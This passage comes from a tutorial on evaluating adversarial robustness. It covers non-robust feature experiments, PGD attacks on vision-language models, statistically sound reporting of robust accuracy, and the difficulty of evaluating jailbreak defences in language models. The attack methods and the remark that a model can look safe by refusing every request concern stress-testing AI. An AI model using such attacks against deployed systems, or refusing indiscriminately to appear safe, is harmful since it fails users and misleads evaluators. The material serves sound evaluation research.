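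Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment tested whether real adversarial changes contain such features. They chose a wrong class for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and changed its label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on the normal test set with its correct labels.

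Such training data looks mislabelled to a person, yet the new network classified 63.3% of the real test images correctly when the wrong classes were random. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would misclassify the real test images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The new network must have learned something from the small changes that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

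This account also explains why adversarial examples often fool other models. Networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, so a change that disturbs those features in one network can disturb them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images. The more accurately an architecture then classified real images, the more often the original network's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained model of that architecture.

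Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the version with random labels. An attack towards "cat" might add a trace of a visible cat-like pattern, and the new network could learn from that. Goh reached 23.5% accuracy in this version with only ten robust linear features. With fixed wrong labels, the same test gave 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing, so leakage cannot explain the 43.7% accuracy in that version. Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but that matches the other paper's ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the possible leak is proportionally larger than Goh's comparison suggests.

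*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran changed PGD so that each step pushed the target network towards a wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the correct one. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its examples produced the same wrong class in a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with the non-transferable examples, accuracy on the real test set was 2.5%.

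Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. The images were almost entirely black or white, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule could classify the images correctly even after changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 was robust after one epoch of training, before it had memorised the wrong labels. Once it had learned nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, it failed under changes of 0.01.

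In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can come from such faults, but claimed that fixing the faults would not be enough because useful fragile features would remain. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's non-transferable examples fit their original explanation of transfer.

Another of their replies is less convincing. They argued that networks trained with fixed wrong labels learn the fragile features in preference to the visible objects. Nakkiran's L∞ repetition gave the opposite result. The new network scored 23.7% when graded against the real class and 40.4% when graded against the wrong label that the visible objects had carried in training. Under an L2 budget, the scores were 33.2% and 27.3%, respectively. Fragile features were useful in both cases, but the attack determined which kind of feature the network relied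 on more.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the fragile features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

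Both causes are well supported, and they call for different responses. If label errors or memorisation cause the problem, as in Nakkiran's black and white images, cleaner data or shorter training may help. If the model depends on fragile features, improving clean accuracy will not remove them, and the owner needs adversarial training or another method that reduces this dependence. The owner can test the model's adversarial examples on an independently trained copy. If many of them also fool the copy, fragile features learned by both models are the more likely cause.

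### Open vision-language models

A vision-language model receives an image and a text, such as a question about the image, and writes an answer. PGD can attack it through the pixels in the same way as a classifier. If $q$ is the question and $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the tokens of the correct answer, a suitable loss is:

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln p(a_j \mid x+\delta,\ q,\ a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Raising this loss makes the correct answer less likely, while the question stays the same.

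Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions about photographs. They used white-box PGD under L∞ budgets, with the number of steps rising from 5 at the smallest budget to 30 at the largest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| L∞ budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
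|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

The results don't support Fox and colleagues' conclusion that Llama was more robust in this set-up, which they based on its smaller drop in accuracy. The attack was probably weak. Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% at a budget of 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255, and LLaVA's was still 51.4% with an unlimited budget, both common signs of a weak attack. Some questions are easy to guess without seeing the image, so even a strong attack might not reduce accuracy to zero, but half the answers is a lot to leave correct. One possible reason is that the loss in the paper's update formula depends on the image and the question but not on the correct answer, so the attack may not have directly targeted that answer.

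Llama's low clean accuracy is also a problem, because a model that already gets most questions wrong has less accuracy to lose. Meta reports 75.2% on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their prompts, image processing or generation settings caused the difference.

A stronger attack lowered scores much more at the same budget. *PA-Attack* (2026) uses the gradients of only the vision encoder, the part that turns the image into numbers for the language model. At a budget of 8/255, it lowered the scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a smaller version of the same model, by an average of 84.9% across several tasks. In Fox and colleagues' test, the 13B version lost less than a tenth of its accuracy at that budget. The models and tasks differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

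Newer models lost less accuracy under the same attack but were still vulnerable. With 300 steps at 8/255, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, fell from 73.3% to 57.0%, and InternVL2-8B's fell from 62.5% to 43.4%. The earlier VT-Attack method reduced Qwen's accuracy only to 68.2%, so switching attacks raised the measured loss from about 5 points to 16.

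Defences for these models can also make PGD miss adversarial examples. *PDA* (2026) describes one that randomly rewords the question and breaks it into parts before the model answers. This defence greatly improved LLaVA's accuracy under standard PGD at 2/255, with almost no loss on clean images. But the random rewording makes the gradients stochastic, so the paper also includes tests with adaptive attacks that target the random steps.

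## Reporting the result accurately

A sound test can still lead to a misleading report, because the same attack results can produce different percentages depending on how the tester combines the attacks and which images they count.

### Combining the attacks

Suppose a model correctly classifies 870 of a tester's 1,000 images before any attack. Attack A causes errors on 400 of the 870, and attack B on 390. 340 images fail under both attacks, 60 only under A and 50 only under B, so 450 fail under at least one attack.

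| Attack | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 87.0% |
| A alone | 470 | 47.0% |
| B alone | 480 | 48.0% |
| A and B, combined image by image | 420 | 42.0% |

The robust accuracy is 42.0%. Reporting 47.0%, the result of the stronger attack, would ignore 50 adversarial examples that the tester found. Averaging the two results to get 47.5% would overstate robust accuracy even more. Croce and colleagues list such averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

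Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ images, the correct figure is on the left:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x)\ \le\ \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_x c_a(x)$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend the left side, though they say the two sides are often very close in practice. Using the left side also avoids the unhelpful conclusion that one model is more robust under attack A and another under attack B.

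A reader can't work out the combined figure from the separate ones. If A and B had succeeded on entirely different images, the classifier would have labeled only 80 images correctly under both attacks, or 8.0%. If A had also succeeded on every image where B did, the combined figure would be 47.0%. The tester should therefore save the result of each attack on each image.

The order of the attacks doesn't affect the total, but it can make the later one look weak. If the tester runs B only on the 470 images that survived A, as AutoAttack would, B breaks only 50, although it would have broken 390 on its own.

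### Choosing the denominator

Robust accuracy counts all test images, whereas attack success rate, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* defines it, counts only those that the model classified correctly to begin with. In the example, the success rate is 450/870, or 51.7%. The two measures are related:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

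Here, robust accuracy is 0.870 × 0.483 = 0.420, or 42.0%. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would instead give 48.3%, which is 6.3 points too high.

The wrong denominator can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model classifies 750 images correctly before the attack and 400 afterwards. Its robust accuracy is 40.0%, lower than the first model's 42.0%. But if you count only the images each model originally got right, the second model looks more robust, with 53.3% still correct compared with 48.3% for the first.

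Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count an attack as successful whenever it changes the model's answer, even if the original answer was wrong. Giving the number of images with each percentage removes most of this ambiguity. If a model can reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them, the report also needs to include how many legitimate inputs it rejects, because a stricter threshold may block more attacks but also more legitimate inputs.

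### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so another set of similar images would give a slightly different result. For a robust accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, the approximate 95% interval is:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Durgule measured a robust accuracy of about 73% for one Fashion-MNIST network. At 73%, the 95% confidence interval is ±0.9 percentage points with 10,000 images and ±2.8 with 1,000.

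To choose the number of images in advance, a tester can use Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) applies it to tests of language models, but it works for any independent sample. To be within $t$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$, it is enough to have:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

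For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, that means about 18,400 images. With the first formula, only about 7,600 are required at an accuracy of 73%, because that formula takes the accuracy into account.

Neither calculation includes the error from a weak attack, which can be far larger. Croce and Hein retested a CIFAR-10 model whose creators had reported a robust accuracy of 66.9%. With 10,000 images, the sampling interval around that figure would be ±0.9 points, but AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy by 40 points, to 26.93%.

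When two models are tested on the same images, McNemar's test uses information that separate confidence intervals ignore. Suppose 420 of 1,000 images survive the attack on one model and 450 on the other, with 40 surviving only on the first and 70 only on the second. The separate intervals overlap, so the difference may look like chance. McNemar's test uses only the 110 images on which the models differ. If the models were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

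That test compares two particular models, not their training methods. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness differed between random training seeds by more than most of the small improvements claimed in earlier work. Seeds with above-average results did not always keep their advantage on a second test set. Anyone who claims a training method is better should therefore train several models with it and report the spread.

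Models that make random choices while classifying need repeated tests too. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack five times on each such model, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy ranged from 0.03 to 0.85 points.

### The effect of shortcuts

A full AutoAttack run on a large network is expensive, so researchers often reduce it. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a new final layer for robust classifiers on a single graphics card and took three shortcuts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

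- using 25% of the test images;
- leaving out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks;
- cutting the number of attack steps from 100 to 40.

Wang estimates that the resulting figures, including those for the original models, are about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. The smaller sample makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. The other two shortcuts can only make the model look more robust, because they leave some adversarial examples unfound.

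The paper's supplement discloses all this, and Wang argues that the comparisons remain fair because the attack settings were the same for every model. They are fair only if the shortcuts weaken the attack equally on both models. Wang acknowledges that the new layer obscures gradients and makes the output jump. A shorter attack could therefore lose more strength against it than against an ordinary final layer. To reduce this risk, Wang also attacked smoother substitutes for the model and ran Square Attack.

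The shortcuts matter most for the smallest claimed improvement, from 42.7% to 43.1% on CIFAR-100. With 2,500 test images, that gain of 0.4 points is about 10 images. By McNemar's test, it would not be significant at the 5% level if more than about 26 images were classified correctly by only one of the two models. The largest gain, 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, is much harder to explain by chance.

### Accuracy against budget

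One robust accuracy figure describes a model at one budget. A curve of accuracy against budget also gives the clean accuracy, how quickly accuracy falls and the budget at which nothing survives. If $d(x)$ is the smallest successful change that the tester has found for image $x$, the curve is:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbf{1}[d(x) > \varepsilon]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. An image that the model misclassifies without an attack has $d(x) = 0$. If the distances for five images are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12 pixel levels, accuracy is 80% without an attack, 60% at a budget of 4, 40% at 8 and 0% at 12.

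FAB searches directly for the smallest perturbation that changes each input's classification, whereas PGD has to run at several budgets to estimate it. A PGD success at one budget is still valid at larger budgets, so the tester should count it there too. The tester should also keep the original results, because carrying successes forward hides any suspicious rise in accuracy at a larger budget.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) shows how much the choice of budget can affect a comparison. The paper reports PGD attacks on the same CIFAR-10 models at several L∞ budgets. The table shows its error rates converted to accuracy, in per cent.

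| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Robust loss (KW) | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Among the four models trained for robustness, the adversarially trained one ranked first at a perturbation budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Reporting only one of these budgets could have made that model look like the best or the worst of the four. Risse and colleagues examined 22 robustness papers from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for a single budget.

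The problem also affects newer models. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that changing the L2 budget moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking. They propose ranking each model by the gap between its curve and the best accuracy any tested model reached at each budget. This avoids choosing one budget, but it combines small and large budgets into a single score, and the score can change when someone adds a new model. An owner who knows which budget matters is better off reading the model's accuracy at that budget from the curve.

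You can plot accuracy against perturbation budget even with limited compute. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes running AutoAttack at several L∞ budgets on 1,024 validation images. The sampling error at each budget is up to about 3 percentage points, which is small enough for a steep fall in accuracy to be visible.

Even a full curve averages over images and can hide the most vulnerable ones. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, researchers chose 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all apparently close to a decision boundary, and mislabelled them. After adversarial training, they tried to make the model predict the true labels by changing the images by up to 8/255. This worked for 91.10% of the images whose wrong labels the model had learned, while an ordinary attack on correctly classified images succeeded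 36.82% of the time. Because the researchers deliberately chose and mislabelled the images, 91.10% is not a failure rate for normal inputs. An owner can look for weak spots more simply by reporting accuracy for each class and inspecting the images that fail at the smallest budgets.

### A sample report

The following report is invented and uses the figures from the first example. Attacks A and B are the two versions of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack.

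| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, release 2.1, trained with PGD at 8/255; checksum of the weights file in the repository |
| Ordinary model for comparison | same architecture, 94.6% clean accuracy on the same images |
| Data | 1,000 test images drawn at random; list of image numbers saved |
| Threat model | white-box, any wrong label counts; L∞ budget 8/255 on pixels from 0 to 1, before normalisation |
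| Attack A | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss, 1 run of 100 steps, all images |
| Attack B | targeted Auto-PGD, DLR loss, 9 runs of 100 steps, all images |
| Further attacks | targeted FAB, 9 runs of 100 steps, and Square Attack, 5,000 queries, on the survivors of A and B |
| Clean accuracy | 870 of 1,000, or 87.0% |
| Robust accuracy | 420 of 1,000, or 42.0%; 95% sampling interval 38.9% to 45.1% |
| Images broken | A 400, B 390, together 450; FAB and Square Attack broke no others |
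| Accuracy at other budgets | 77.4% at 2/255, 66.8% at 4/255, 8.9% at 16/255, 0% at 32/255 |
| Checks | doubling the Auto-PGD steps broke no more images; saved PNG files reloaded and reclassified; largest change 8/255 |
| Not tested | L2 changes, rotation, cropping, attacks designed for this model |
| Code and seeds | attack script and commit number in the repository; PyTorch 2.4.1; attack seed 0, sampling seed 1 |

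The owner could write, "After AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the model still classified 42.0% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly." Saying that the model "withstands 42% of attacks" would be wrong, because 42% is the share of images classified correctly. "At least 42% robust" would also be wrong, because a stronger attack could only lower the figure for these images.

Bunzel recommends the comparison with an ordinary model, noting that a clean accuracy of 84% could reflect a loss of 2 points or 10. An owner might accept a 2-point loss in exchange for robustness but not a 10-point loss.

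Carlini and colleagues advise describing a few different, carefully tuned attacks instead of filling a large table with similar ones. They also ask researchers to release the exact model they tested, its code and a one-line command that classifies an input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as evaluating them.

### Citing earlier results

If a later attack lowers a defence's robust accuracy, new work should cite the lower figure. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence reported to have 99% robust accuracy until another team reduced it to 80%. They say of the 99% figure, "The original result is wrong." The model was equally vulnerable before the later attack, which found adversarial examples that already existed.

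Citing a figure that has since been corrected can hide real progress. Suppose a new CIFAR-10 defence keeps 50% accuracy under strong attacks. It looks 17 points worse than the model that Croce and Hein retested if the comparison uses the 66.9% originally reported for that model, although it is 23 points better than the corrected figure of 26.93%.

The correction has to use the original claim's threat model. Carlini and colleagues explain that if a defence is claimed to be robust only to L2 changes of up to 1.5, finding L∞ adversarial examples outside that limit is useful research but does not refute the claim. The new attack also needs checking. The first reply to "Ensemble everything everywhere" reported accuracy close to zero because its attack had exceeded the budget.

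### Why well-defined tests are still useful

Researchers can correct such mistakes because a classifier test has a precise definition of success. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on attacks has moved to language models, where the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

An attack on a classifier succeeds if a permitted change produces a wrong label. Success against a language model may mean getting a "harmful" answer, and "harmful" has no formal definition. There is also no natural limit on the attacker, who can write any prompt and sometimes retrain the model. In an image test, the budget roughly preserves the picture's meaning, but a language model that should never explain how to build a bomb has to refuse however the user phrases the request.

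The problem is harder to solve because gradients are less useful for finding attacks on text. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. That may change as AI agents improve automated attacks, as they did in *Claudini*. Defenders also have less theory, because they can't certify a model against an undefined set of attacks.

Evaluations often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge can make mistakes, and a defence that filters answers in a similar way may score well because both miss the same harmful answers. A model can also look safe by refusing every request. If the developer updates a closed model without notice, other researchers may be unable to repeat the test.

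Rando and colleagues consider several objections, including that researchers may finally be working on real security problems instead of artificial ones, and that newer models seem harder to attack. They accept that average-case safety may be improving, but see little progress against the worst case. They recommend that researchers state whether they want to expose a real vulnerability or advance scientific understanding. A vague definition of harm may be acceptable for the first purpose, but the second needs narrow problems with measurable answers.

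Testing classifiers within fixed budgets is still worthwhile because two teams can check each other's adversarial examples, even though few real attackers observe such limits. Rando and colleagues note that defending classifiers within these limits remains an unsolved problem after a decade of work, and they see little hope for broader problems if researchers can't make progress on this one. But such progress might not carry over to language models, because a defence against small pixel changes may depend on limits that those models lack.
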